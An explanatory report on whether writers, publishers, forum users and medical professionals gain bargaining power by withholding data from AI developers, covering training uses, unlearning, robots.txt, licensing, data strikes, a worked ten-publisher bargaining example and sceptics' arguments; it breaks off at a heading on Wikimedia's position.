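# Withholding data from AI developers: what professions and publishers gain by it

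## What is withheld, and how AI developers use it

Withholding data from AI developers means refusing to let them use writing, images, recordings or records until they meet certain terms. Screenwriters, actors, newspapers, forum users, doctors and hospitals have tried this or hold data that would let them try. It matters because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their systems largely from other people's work. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it. Later stages of its development use narrower material, such as graded exercises or experts' judgments. People who study the subject disagree about whether refusal gives anyone bargaining power, partly because a developer can use the same newspaper article in four ways, and a refusal affects some uses more than others.

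### Four uses of data

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text or media. The model predicts the next piece of a sequence, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better. A newspaper article usually enters the training data through a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages, and material from the company's own crawler, GPTBot. It gives the total as more than ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same size range for Claude Opus 5 and adds that some of the text came from physical texts the company had acquired.

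Medical records can also be used for pretraining. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, trained on de-identified records from a pool covering more than 300 million patients. The method turns each chart into a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a prescription or a death, and trains the model to predict the next event. Given a real patient's chart, the model can generate possible continuations, which a researcher can use to estimate, for example, the chance of a return to hospital within 30 days.

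Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour through later training on chosen examples, expert judgments and graded tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how a news article becomes a graded task. One model reads the article and writes up to three questions about the reported event, each with a short answer taken from the text. A second model discards ambiguous questions and removes hints. The model in training then answers with a stated probability, and is rewarded both for being right and for being suitably confident. This process produced 52,183 usable questions from 248,321 articles, and a fairly small model trained on them matched much larger commercial ones at forecasting. The training needed the articles as dependable records that a certain thing had happened by a certain date, and their prose hardly mattered.

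In other fields, developers commission the material. OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of office work for GPT-6 Astra. The company reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that over 260 physicians gave more than 600,000 pieces of feedback on model outputs.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks something and using them in the answer. A chatbot does this when it opens a newspaper's web page to answer a question about this morning's election result, or when it consults a patient's chart. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), US users can connect their medical records, and ChatGPT will, with permission, use them to compare a new test result with older ones, for instance. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on those records.

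Evaluation data are the test questions, graded cases and expert verdicts that developers use to measure a model. They are most useful when the model has not trained on them. One sample question from Chandak and colleagues is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer comes from a Guardian live blog, and the date falls within the months that the team kept back for testing. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from online medical communities, with 16,702 marking criteria drawn from the replies of verified physicians. Of the 38 models tested, 84 per cent did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. The gap may come partly from models having seen the older cases and partly from outdated medical knowledge. The models recovered much of the loss once they could look up current evidence, which suggests that outdated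 knowledge accounts for a good deal of it. Either way, a developer needs new cases to measure its model's performance.

Outsiders know only roughly what goes into a given model. EU law obliges developers to publish summaries of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for them. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 such summaries and found problems of vagueness and incompleteness. Asked whether it had commercial licences from right holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no. Anthropic ticked yes but did not name any of them. A newspaper could not learn from either form how many of its articles the model had processed, so it would struggle to say what its refusal is worth.

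### Why training is hard to undo

Once a developer has trained on a document, its influence is mixed with everything else in the model's internal numbers. Anthropic tells people who want their personal data erased that its models do not store text like a database, which limits its ability to find what relates to one person. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, users who switch off the training setting keep their chats out of future training, but this does not remove them from existing models or training runs already under way.

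Researchers call attempts to remove data from a trained model "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out a strict test for it: the altered model must be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data that someone wants removed. A looser version allows a small, stated difference. Large models can rarely meet the strict test, and retraining from scratch, which would meet it trivially, is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, as *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, points out.

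Developers can stop a model from repeating material more easily than they can remove what it learned from that material. Yoon and colleagues argue that the two are different, since rephrasing a question, asking it in another language or training the model a little further will often bring the material back. They give the example of a developer that trains a model on worked solutions in mathematics without permission and must later "unlearn" them. The model may refuse to reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them.

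The largest copyright settlement so far did not require the developer to delete any models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after authors accused it of training on pirated books, and The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reported final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files, but a comment in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* counted it a win for the company that it did not have to break its models. However, the authors' lawyers note in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certified it had used none of those files in a commercial model, so there may have been no commercial model to destroy. In a 2021 case cited in *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), the US Federal Trade Commission did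 make a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had built from them.

Withholding affects developers much more in retrieval than in training, because an answer about today's news needs today's page. OpenAI lets website owners control the two uses separately, so a site can block GPTBot, which collects training material, and still admit the crawler that feeds ChatGPT's search answers. If a site blocks the search crawler, the change takes effect in about a day, and the site then appears in ChatGPT's search results as a bare link at most. However, when a user asks ChatGPT about a particular page, a third program may fetch it, and OpenAI warns that the site's stated rules may not apply. Patients have more control than website owners. If they disconnect their records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, although anything already in their chat history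 stays until they delete the chats.

### Four forms of withholding

The most common technical block against crawlers is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it does not want. Compliance is voluntary, but the internet company Cloudflare began enforcing these files at network level in December 2024 for sites that use its service, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Paywalls and passwords also block crawlers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers respect them. Reuters and the Associated Press had blocked even Common Crawl, so Chandak and colleagues worked from other outlets.

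A legal reservation is a right holder's declaration that it does not permit the use. It matters most under an opt-out rule, which allows use unless the right holder or person objects. EU copyright law has such a rule for text and data mining. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respecting these reservations, and both cite robots.txt as one way they do so, so a single line in a file can serve as both a block and a reservation. Courts are still deciding how far the law backs a refusal elsewhere.

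A contract lets a party refuse some uses and sell others. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, both won clauses on AI in 2023, and news publishers sign licences. OpenAI says its partnerships may cover the right to display a partner's content or access to non-public archives, and that it does not pursue them solely to get publicly available data. If that is accurate, publishers have little to sell OpenAI in public articles for pretraining, and more in retrieval rights and material they have kept off the open web.

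The last form of withholding is not producing the data at all. A forum user stops answering questions, or a doctor declines to write test cases for a developer. No crawler can get around this, since there is nothing to copy. It does not protect what the person has already published.

In a data strike, many people together withhold their data to weaken a system that depends on it. Vincent and colleagues, whose paper did much to define these terms, also count deleting past data as a strike, where the law gives people the right to delete it.

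Consumer boycotters withhold their business rather than their data. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 post on frontier AI, discusses QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI whose organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. Boycotting a chatbot can also withhold data, since conversations can become training data. But a subscriber can keep paying and turn off the training setting, or cancel and leave years of blog posts open to crawlers.

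Unlike people who withhold data, those who engage in data poisoning keep contributing, but they deliberately supply corrupt data. Vincent and colleagues cite work in which tampering with less than 1 per cent of a training set changed how a classifier performed. Poisoning involves deception, may be illegal, and can harm other people who rely on the system. If the developer detects and deletes the bad data, the campaign in effect becomes a data strike.

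### Leverage

Leverage here means how much a refusal would hurt the developer compared with how much it would hurt the party that refuses. Vincent and colleagues use "data leverage" more broadly, to include poisoning data and giving it to a competitor, but they also note that people who stop contributing data to a system often make it worse for themselves first. A newspaper that blocks ChatGPT's search crawler, for example, may lose readers who would have followed a link.

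How much a developer loses when data is withheld depends heavily on whether it can get other data that gives it much the same capability. For forecasting questions, substitutes seem easy to find. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* drew its training articles from Forbes, CNN, Deutsche Welle, the Hindustan Times and the Irish Times. *AlphaBet* (2026), a later forecasting project, built a similar set but replaced the first three with the Economic Times, Fox News and Mint. No single outlet could have stopped either project by refusing. An expert who can judge answers about a rare disease may be much harder to replace, though OpenAI reports using AI-generated data to fill in domains where specialised material is scarce.

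### Maker, owner and host

The person who wants to withhold data from AI developers often can't. The maker produced the data, the owner holds the legal right to it, and the host stores it and can grant access. The table shows the usual arrangement in each case, but every row has exceptions.

| Data | Maker | Owner | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay | Screenwriter | Studio that commissioned it | Studio |
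| Performance | Actor | Studio or producer owns the recording; the actor may keep rights in voice and likeness | Studio or streaming service |
| News article | Reporter | Publisher | Publisher's website; copies in archives such as Common Crawl |
| Forum answer | User who wrote it | The user, who grants the platform a broad licence | Platform, such as Reddit |
| Patient record | Clinicians, from what the patient tells them and from tests | Hospital or practice in most places, with rights of access for the patient | Hospital and its software supplier |

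The people who produce data can be far removed from those who control it, as Epic's medical records show. Clinicians wrote the notes about their patients, and the records are held in a shared database called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes the database's governing body as a council that the participating health systems elect from among themselves. A health system on the council might be able to act on an objection to the Curiosity model, which was trained on Cosmos data, but a nurse would have no obvious way to do so.

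### Pace and terms of automation

Those who withhold data may want to affect the pace of automation or its terms. The pace is how soon AI comes to do a task widely. The terms are who consents, who gets paid, who gets the credit and who keeps work when it does.

The screenwriters' 2023 agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring a writer to use AI, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts. The actors won consent and payment rules for digital replicas, which are AI-made likenesses or voices of identifiable performers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that screenwriters may still choose to use AI, and that their agreement left open whether studios may train models on their work. Such agreements are still the exception.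 The same work cites a 2025 finding by Eurofound, an EU agency, that 20 per cent of the services unions in its study reported a collective agreement addressing AI.

Better terms for data holders don't necessarily slow AI development, and could speed it up. A hospital that shares its records under a generous licence gives the developer better data, so software may take over part of its clinicians' work sooner. Even if a refusal slowed a developer down, those who refused could be left without a contract when the technology arrived.

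## The view that withholding gives bargaining power

AI developers depend on other people's work, so some people think those who make it can win good terms by withholding it, provided that enough of them refuse together. Economists and computer scientists were making this argument before ChatGPT existed. One of its main advocates, the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent, has since revised his view of which data gives people the most power.

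### From data as labour to data leverage

The technologist Jaron Lanier suggested in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that companies should pay people for what they contribute online. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier co-wrote, turned this into an economic argument. Companies usually treat user data as capital that they create by observing willing people. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought that this ignored users' part in making the data, weakened their incentive to contribute and distributed the gains unequally. They described the dominant platforms as monopsonists, buyers so powerful that sellers have to accept their price, and suggested that competition, regulation or "a data labor movement" could counter this power. In a piece for Brookings, a US think tank, they added that paid data work might give people income and a sense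 of purpose if automation removed many traditional jobs.

In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl called for "data unions", which would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the people who supply the data.

In 2021, Vincent and colleagues asked what users could do to a company that ignored them. They defined data leverage as the "power derived from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data", and described three "levers" for using it. Data strikes and data poisoning harm the company's own systems, while conscious data contribution helps a rival. For example, users might switch to another search engine, or download their data from one service and give it to a competitor.

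The choice between withholding data and giving it to a rival depends largely on how many people take part. A model usually learns a lot from the first examples it gets and less from each further one. A company with billions of users may therefore see little effect when a few thousand leave, but a small rival could improve a great deal with the same people's data. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80 per cent of the best performance it could achieve. A small group would generally do better to help a rival, while a very large one could do serious damage by withholding its data.

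Organisers can also aim a strike at part of a system. They might try to worsen a film service's recommendations for comedies, or recruit its heaviest users, whose data matters more. Conscious data contribution, in which people give their data to a rival, lets them keep using the original service without making it worse for themselves, as a strike usually does. But a rival with a better model may still lack the money or customers to put pressure on the original company. The framework also works badly for shared resources such as Wikipedia. Vincent and colleagues expected that a strike or a poisoning campaign there would do more harm than good, because it would hurt readers everywhere as well as the targeted companies.

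### Why information sells for so little

People who produce information are often paid little for it, even when many others want it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, call this an "information market failure" and trace it mainly to the low cost of copying. In a competitive market, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit, and one more copy of an article costs almost nothing. Information is also hard to sell because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers can't judge it without seeing it and have little reason to pay once they have.

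Societies have supported the production of information by making it harder to copy or use, through copyright, patents and secrecy, or by funding it from taxes. Producers also had some accidental protection, because extracting what was useful from many documents took time and skill. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that AI removes much of that protection. A model can absorb the facts and ideas in thousands of articles without reproducing their wording, and copyright does not cover facts and ideas.

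They expect that most of the value would then go to whoever has the capital to act on the information. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few actors would end up with nearly all of it. They also expect that people would publish less or keep their work secret, leaving developers with worse data. This gives developers as a group a reason to pay, but each would still prefer its competitors to pay. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), from RadicalxChange, the foundation where Prewitt works, argues that no company can afford to pay for data while its rivals train on the same material for free.

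Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose collective bargaining for information, in which organisations representing many producers would negotiate with developers over payment, permitted uses and what the developer must report. They don't expect regulation to be enough, because AI companies have a lot of political influence and governments would struggle to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that freely available models would solve the problem, since profiting from those models still takes capital.

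Their most urgent request is an explicit exemption from competition law, or "safe harbour", because producers who agree on a price together may be breaking that law. RadicalxChange points out that the US gave farm cooperatives such an exemption in 1922, and that the Trump administration, in its legislative framework for AI, now urges Congress to do something similar for right holders.

At least one AI company has considered the underlying complaint. An internal memo circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 and later became public through a copyright lawsuit. According to RadicalxChange, it warned that a few large companies were concentrating the profits from many people's work while "making the human labor obsolete" in the long run. The memo suggested giving data producers a share of the profits from the models they helped train, which no AI company has done.

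RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes a form of collective bargaining that puts less weight on withholding existing data than on producing new datasets that a whole sector controls. "Trusted data intermediaries" would hold the data and negotiate for the people in it. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, thinks these bodies could be "tomorrow's version of labor unions", but only if they hold data that developers cannot get elsewhere.

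Prewitt suggests that a group could also train an open model on its data and compete with the leading companies in its own field, which would give it an alternative if talks broke down. He accepts that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general-purpose models. The examples so far are small. RadicalxChange and its partners have set up a legal framework for a dataset of UK choir recordings, and are building a tool that lets news organisations control who may train on their work. RadicalxChange does not mention terms agreed with any major developer in its account of the two projects.

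### An example with ten publishers

A made-up example shows why advocates emphasize acting in groups. Suppose ten similar publishers hold archives that one developer wants, and the developer loses $10 million × (k/10)² if k of them refuse. One refusal costs it $100,000, five cost $2.5 million, and ten cost $10 million. The loss rises faster than the number of refusals because the archives overlap. If one publisher refuses, the other nine still cover most of the same events, but the last few to refuse take away coverage that nobody else can supply. Suppose also that refusing costs the publishers nothing, and that each deal splits the developer's gain equally between the two sides.

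If the other nine publishers have signed, the last one's archive adds $100,000 in value for the developer, and the publisher gets half, or $50,000. If every publisher bargains from this position, the ten get $500,000 in total. If they bargain as one, the developer stands to lose $10 million without a deal, so they get half of that, which is $5 million in total or $500,000 each. Individual deals don't pay the publishers for most of what the archives are worth together, because the developer can always tell each publisher that it has the other nine.

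| Situation | Developer could lose $10 million | Substitute data halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each bargains singly, with the other nine signed | $50,000 each | $25,000 each |
| All ten bargain jointly | $500,000 each | $250,000 each |
| Nine refuse and one sells | $950,000 for the seller | $475,000 for the seller |
| The remaining nine then sell jointly | $450,000 each | $225,000 each |

The group's success also gives each publisher a reason to leave it. When nine refuse, one sale cuts the developer's loss from $10 million to $8.1 million, and the seller gets half of the $1.9 million difference. Its $950,000 is nearly twice its share of the joint deal. If the other nine have already sold, the last publisher gets $50,000 by selling and nothing by refusing. Each publisher therefore does better by selling whatever the others do, although all ten would be better off if none of them sold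 separately. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) found a connection to the same dilemma when they modelled creators who decide whether to share their work with a platform's AI in return for part of its revenue.

A defector gets $950,000 only if the developer believes that the other nine will keep withholding. If the developer expects them all to sell eventually, it has no reason to offer the first seller more than $50,000. In that case the group can collapse without anyone getting a good price.

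Both results depend on how much the archives overlap. With no overlap, each refusal would cost the developer $1 million, and each publisher would get $500,000 whether it bargained alone or jointly. If any one archive could fully replace the other nine, a publisher bargaining alone would get nothing. Publishers bargaining jointly would still get $500,000 each, but the first to break ranks could ask for $5 million. So publishers with more interchangeable data have more need of a group, but the group is also harder to keep together.

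If the developer could make up half the loss with data from outside the group, every figure in the example would halve. The publishers would still get ten times as much together as they would alone, but the cost of organising would stay the same. If organising cost each publisher $300,000, the group would be worth forming without the substitute data, when joining would gain a member $450,000, but not with it, when joining would gain $225,000.

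Refusing usually costs the publisher something as well. If a lone publisher would lose $30,000 worth of readers by refusing, the price it can get falls from $50,000 to $35,000, because the developer knows the publisher also wants a deal. If it would lose $100,000 worth, the price falls to zero.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, reach a similar conclusion about employees, whose recorded calls and screens can train software to do their jobs. In their model, workers bargain with a single firm. If each worker owns their own data, all are willing to sell, but each sale makes the firm less dependent on the others. All the workers can end up worse off than if the AI did not exist, and if their data are perfect substitutes, they get none of the gains. If the workers own the data collectively, a breakdown in talks leaves the firm with nobody's data, and both sides are better off than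 without AI.

Workers don't seem to see it this way. Cullen and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,039 US workers and told some of them that workplace recordings can train AI. Those workers became less willing to document what they do, and 70 per cent of them wanted the right to sell their data individually, the most popular of the three policies offered. The model leaves out disagreements within the union, so it doesn't show whether a collective would survive the temptation in the ten-publisher example.

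Using bargaining power to win payment for data may not protect people's work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform whose AI competes with two creators. If one of them withholds data, the AI's output gets worse and customers have to put more effort into prompting it. In the model, both creators contribute their data whenever the AI finds buyers, and paying them can increase displacement.

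### Rare experts and evaluation data

Since 2021, training sets have grown so much that most people's individual data hardly matters. In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (March 2026), Vincent illustrates this with invented numbers. One person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent in a dataset of ten people, but add only a thousandth of a percentage point in a dataset of ten million. *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, a 2025 post in his newsletter, Data Leverage, says creators in most data markets will have "near zero individual leverage".

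Vincent now thinks small groups have the best chance if they hold data that few others can supply. As developers apply general models to more fields, they need people who know each one. A narrow field may have only ten true experts, who are much easier to organise than ten million users. He expects developers to respond to refusals by using licensed, private or AI-generated data, but argues that this "pushes leverage toward scarce data" rather than removing it.

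Vincent is most optimistic about evaluation data. In March 2025, he argued in his newsletter, Data Leverage, that a company selling an AI research assistant for every subject needs experts in every subject to judge its reports. For a rough estimate, he assumed 700,000 test reports, a tenth of the number of articles in English Wikipedia. At five hours each and $200 an hour, they would cost $700 million to judge, or $1.4 billion with two experts per report. A developer could test a much smaller sample, so this is an estimate of the cost of very thorough testing, not of what experts could demand. Still, he thinks organised experts could make it practically impossible to measure how well AI does in their field.

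The developer would also need to know that the experts had done the work themselves. Many people now use language models at work, and a test that compares AI with answers partly written by AI is not very useful. Vincent expects companies to resort to screen recording or webcams, which many experts might resent.

He thinks doctors and lawyers are in the best position because they already have professional organisations. A developer can use another company's doctors to mark test answers, but it would be harder to replace a medical college's public approval of a model. Ordinary office workers are in a much weaker position. They rarely have a union, their employers usually own what they produce, and a large firm can record its staff at work and use the results as a test without asking them.

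Data Leverage's *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit*, from October 2025, makes two testable predictions: that at least one professional organisation in a field such as medicine or law will refuse to approve a capable model, and that AI companies will try to weaken experts' bargaining position by hiring them mostly on temporary contracts and giving them little contact with one another. The companies already have the means to do the second, because firms such as Mercor, Surge and Scale sell developers access to experts in medicine, law and finance, as Data Leverage noted in April 2026. Vincent would prefer "data guilds" that set standards and bargain for their members, though he admits that they could turn into cartels.

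He acknowledges that this kind of leverage also has limits. In coding and mathematics, software can check many answers, so developers depend less on human judges. The experts' position is strongest just after a new kind of product appears, when nobody knows how good it is, and weakens later. Old tests can also become good training data, so a doctor who writes difficult cases for an evaluation this year may be helping to train next year's model.

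### What the view depends on

The case for withholding rests on four premises, any of which may be false for a given group. The first is that the data matters to the developer, which researchers can test by training models with and without it. In the ten-publisher example, if the developer would lose only $10,000 without the data, the publishers would get $500 each even if they were perfectly united.

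To gain bargaining power by withholding data, people also have to control it, and often someone else does. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the data's creators. The other 17 paid intermediaries. News Corp, for example, was paid, but its journalists were not. At Le Monde, by contrast, the journalists' union won them 25 per cent of the revenue. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) likewise found that individual creators are typically left out when companies that gather data make deals with AI developers. A publisher may therefore have bargaining power that doesn't benefit its reporters.

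The refusal also has to be enforceable. If a developer can take the data anyway, refusing does it no harm, and a group of any size will get nothing. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even publishers may have little bargaining power if the industry can go without licences. Better methods of measuring what each document is worth would help the two sides compare offers, but would not change this. RadicalxChange notes that the company asking to license older work often already has a copy. The seller can then refuse future material or threaten to sue, but can't withhold what the developer has.

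Finally, the group has to stay together. Prewitt accepts that intermediaries would sometimes have to overrule individual members, as unions do. Yet RadicalxChange also wants everyone to have the right to leave an intermediary, and in the ten-publisher example that right could be worth $950,000. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy* proposes setting prices and terms for a whole sector, so that developers can't get round the group by dealing with its members one at a time.

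Even that would not bind people outside the sector. Vincent gives the example of a writers' collective that is close to a deal when a research group releases a large set of textbooks on the same subjects under an open licence. The developer trains on the textbooks, and the writers' work could become worthless to it. He calls this "accidental scabbing", since the researchers would have broken the strike without knowing about it.

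## The views that withholding does little, or harms the public

Sceptics think withholding data has little effect on AI developers, because they already have the old data, need very little from any one source and can find substitutes. Open-web advocates worry that researchers, libraries, small developers and ordinary readers may lose material they rely on.

Both camps have put their arguments to a federal court in New York, where The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over training data. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge allowed 56 briefs from outsiders in November 2026. OpenAI makes the sceptical case in detail in its own filings, but these are advocacy, since the company may have to pay less if the court agrees that each work adds little.

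### Why developers might not notice a refusal

Many refusals come too late. OpenAI told the court that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Its later models used Common Crawl and other public websites, where at least some of the same books also appeared. Authors can't now withhold those copies. Newspapers have the same problem with their archives. OpenAI says that over 95 per cent of the Times works at issue came out before the company existed, and two-thirds before 1981.

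Publishers can still withhold new articles, and old data goes out of date. OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT because the early version was, in the company's words, "blind to the world" after its training data ended.

Sceptics also point out that any one source contributes little. OpenAI says that training a useful model takes between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words, and calls any given work "an infinitesimally small part of the whole". *A Game of Thrones* has 305,507 words, so it would supply about one word in 33 million of a ten-trillion-word training set. OpenAI argues that the cost of negotiating a licence would far exceed the benefit of having the book.

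The argument that withholding does little is weaker for large groups of publishers. The publishers in the case are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At an assumed average of 800 words each, those works would total about 8.6 billion words, which is less than 0.1 per cent of ten trillion words but nearly 3 per cent of 300 billion. A group's share of the words may also be a poor guide to what a model would lose without them, because some sources cover things that others don't.

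In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) models what happens if developers and right holders can't negotiate. He thinks this is a reasonable assumption for large models, because one dataset alone contains hundreds of thousands of books and it is hard to tell what each contributed. In the model, creators choose how much to invest in quality, and an AI company can build a good product more cheaply if it trains on their work. But the AI can sometimes leak a creator's content to users who haven't bought the original. A 20 per cent chance of leakage cuts a creator's revenue by 20 per cent for work of a given quality, which weakens the incentive to invest. Gans finds that free training is better for society than a ban when the content reduces AI costs by a lot relative to the harm from leakage.

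He also considers a compromise in which the AI company trains on everything and creators can sue for lost profits if their losses pass a threshold. In his model, this can do better than either free training or a ban if the company can afford the payments.

However, Gans's model doesn't show that withholding is useless, because it rules out bargaining. It also assumes infinitely many creators, so no single refusal could matter. Gans accepts that negotiation may be possible when a system retrieves particular documents. In later work he found that copyright protection can be desirable when the parties can negotiate, especially if they do so before training.

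Another group of economists wrote *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* for the US Copyright Office. They expect no deal when arranging a licence would cost more than the work is worth to the developer, and they think this would usually be efficient. The law professor Matthew Sag goes further. One heading in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) reads "Content licensing at internet scale is impossible".

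### Substitute data

If a source refuses, the developer may be able to get similar material elsewhere, and sometimes the very same work. OpenAI argues that it could have obtained the authors' books from libraries or booksellers, and Anthropic has acquired physical texts for training. An author who declines to sign a licence can't easily stop a developer from buying a copy, and would then need a court to rule that training on it requires permission.

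Newspapers can't keep facts to themselves. OpenAI's examples are Gustavo Dudamel's appointment at the New York Philharmonic and the battery life of the new iPhone, which many outlets will have reported. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a better position, but perhaps only until competitors repeat the main points.

Models can also learn about a work from what others write about it. OpenAI suggests that a model could learn who Frodo Baggins is from thousands of reviews, blog posts and short excerpts. If so, it would know the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* even if Tolkien's publisher had kept the novels out of every training set, though it might not learn to write like Tolkien.

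Developers can also buy data from other publishers. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* mentions partnerships with over 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Hearst, News Corp and Vox Media. OpenAI still has these partners when the Times refuses, as in the ten-publisher example.

Finally, developers can generate data, as OpenAI already does, but generated text is a substitute only if a model trained on it performs about as well.

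The substitutes argument is most convincing for pretraining on published text, because many sources can supply the general knowledge and fluent language a developer wants. It is less convincing for unpublished patient records or a rare specialist's judgment.

### Competition from abroad

In 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to support fair use for AI training, arguing that the US needed it to stay ahead of China, as TechSpot reported. The administration has since made a similar argument in court. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that AI matters for national security, for example in analysing intelligence, and notes that some countries do not consistently respect American intellectual property. If US developers had to pay for training data and developers in those countries did not, the Americans would be at a disadvantage.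 On this view, a US licensing requirement would not keep a writer's work out of AI systems, because developers elsewhere would use it anyway.

The argument that withholding harms the public only works if the withheld data makes a real difference to what models can do. But sceptics also say that each source adds almost nothing. Both claims could be true if a single refusal has much less effect than a rule requiring licences for everything, and the Department of Justice is mainly worried about such a rule. In that case, the argument has little bearing on whether one newspaper should hold out for better terms.

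This argument also applies only to data that foreign developers can get. They can copy a public website as easily as OpenAI can, but a hospital's unpublished records are closed to both. If American doctors refused to grade medical answers, a Chinese company would not gain access to those doctors.

The Department of Justice says that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation", whether or not it threatened the industry's survival, though in a footnote it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. It also notes that publishers can sell access to real-time and paywalled content whatever the courts decide about training, and that some already do. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026), a sceptical response to the government, points out that developers have an obvious financial interest in treating other people's books, articles and photographs as free.

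### How refusals might harm everyone else

Several groups with no AI products to sell have sided with OpenAI in the New York case. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, and Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet. So have Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, and both the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries. The two library associations filed their brief jointly with the American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups, so it doesn't represent only readers' interests.

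These groups made similar arguments before the OpenAI case. In 2025, EFF, Public Knowledge, the Internet Archive and a coalition of library associations supported Ross Intelligence, a small legal research company that Thomson Reuters had sued (Library Copyright Alliance, *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*, 2025).

One worry is that refusals aimed at a few AI companies will close the web to everyone. The best-known evidence comes from *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supply training data. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4. Longpre and colleagues warned that this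 would affect academic research and non-commercial AI as well as companies. Their figures describe 2024 and count what websites asked for, not what crawlers stopped copying.

A newspaper that blocks Common Crawl can harm people outside its dispute with AI developers, because universities use the same web archive as large developers. OpenAI would still have its own crawler, its older copies and enough money to buy a licence, while a university group may have none of these. The damage isn't always serious, though. Chandak and colleagues, for example, could still build their forecasting questions from other newspapers.

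A paywall that keeps out AI developers also shuts out readers who don't subscribe. The economists who wrote for the US Copyright Office expect some websites funded by advertising to switch to subscriptions, because a paywall forces developers to negotiate. They think a website could switch even if AI took none of its customers, because the chance of selling a licence would be reason enough.

Another worry is that only rich companies will be able to afford licences. EFF says that copyright "gives the most powerful companies even more control" and does not check Big Tech. The Department of Justice warns of an "oligopoly on LLM training" and adds that most of the fees would go to old media companies with large archives. Suppose a set of licences costs $50 million. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI would spend 1 per cent more, but a university group with a budget of $5 million would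 need ten times that amount.

Libraries and disabled readers have a specific interest in fair use. In 2014, in a case about the HathiTrust digital library, a US appeals court ruled that fair use allowed libraries to scan whole books so that people could search them and so that readers who can't use print could have accessible copies. If judges narrowed fair use to make AI companies pay, they might also weaken the protection for projects like HathiTrust, though they could write a ruling that avoided this.

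### Wikimedia's position

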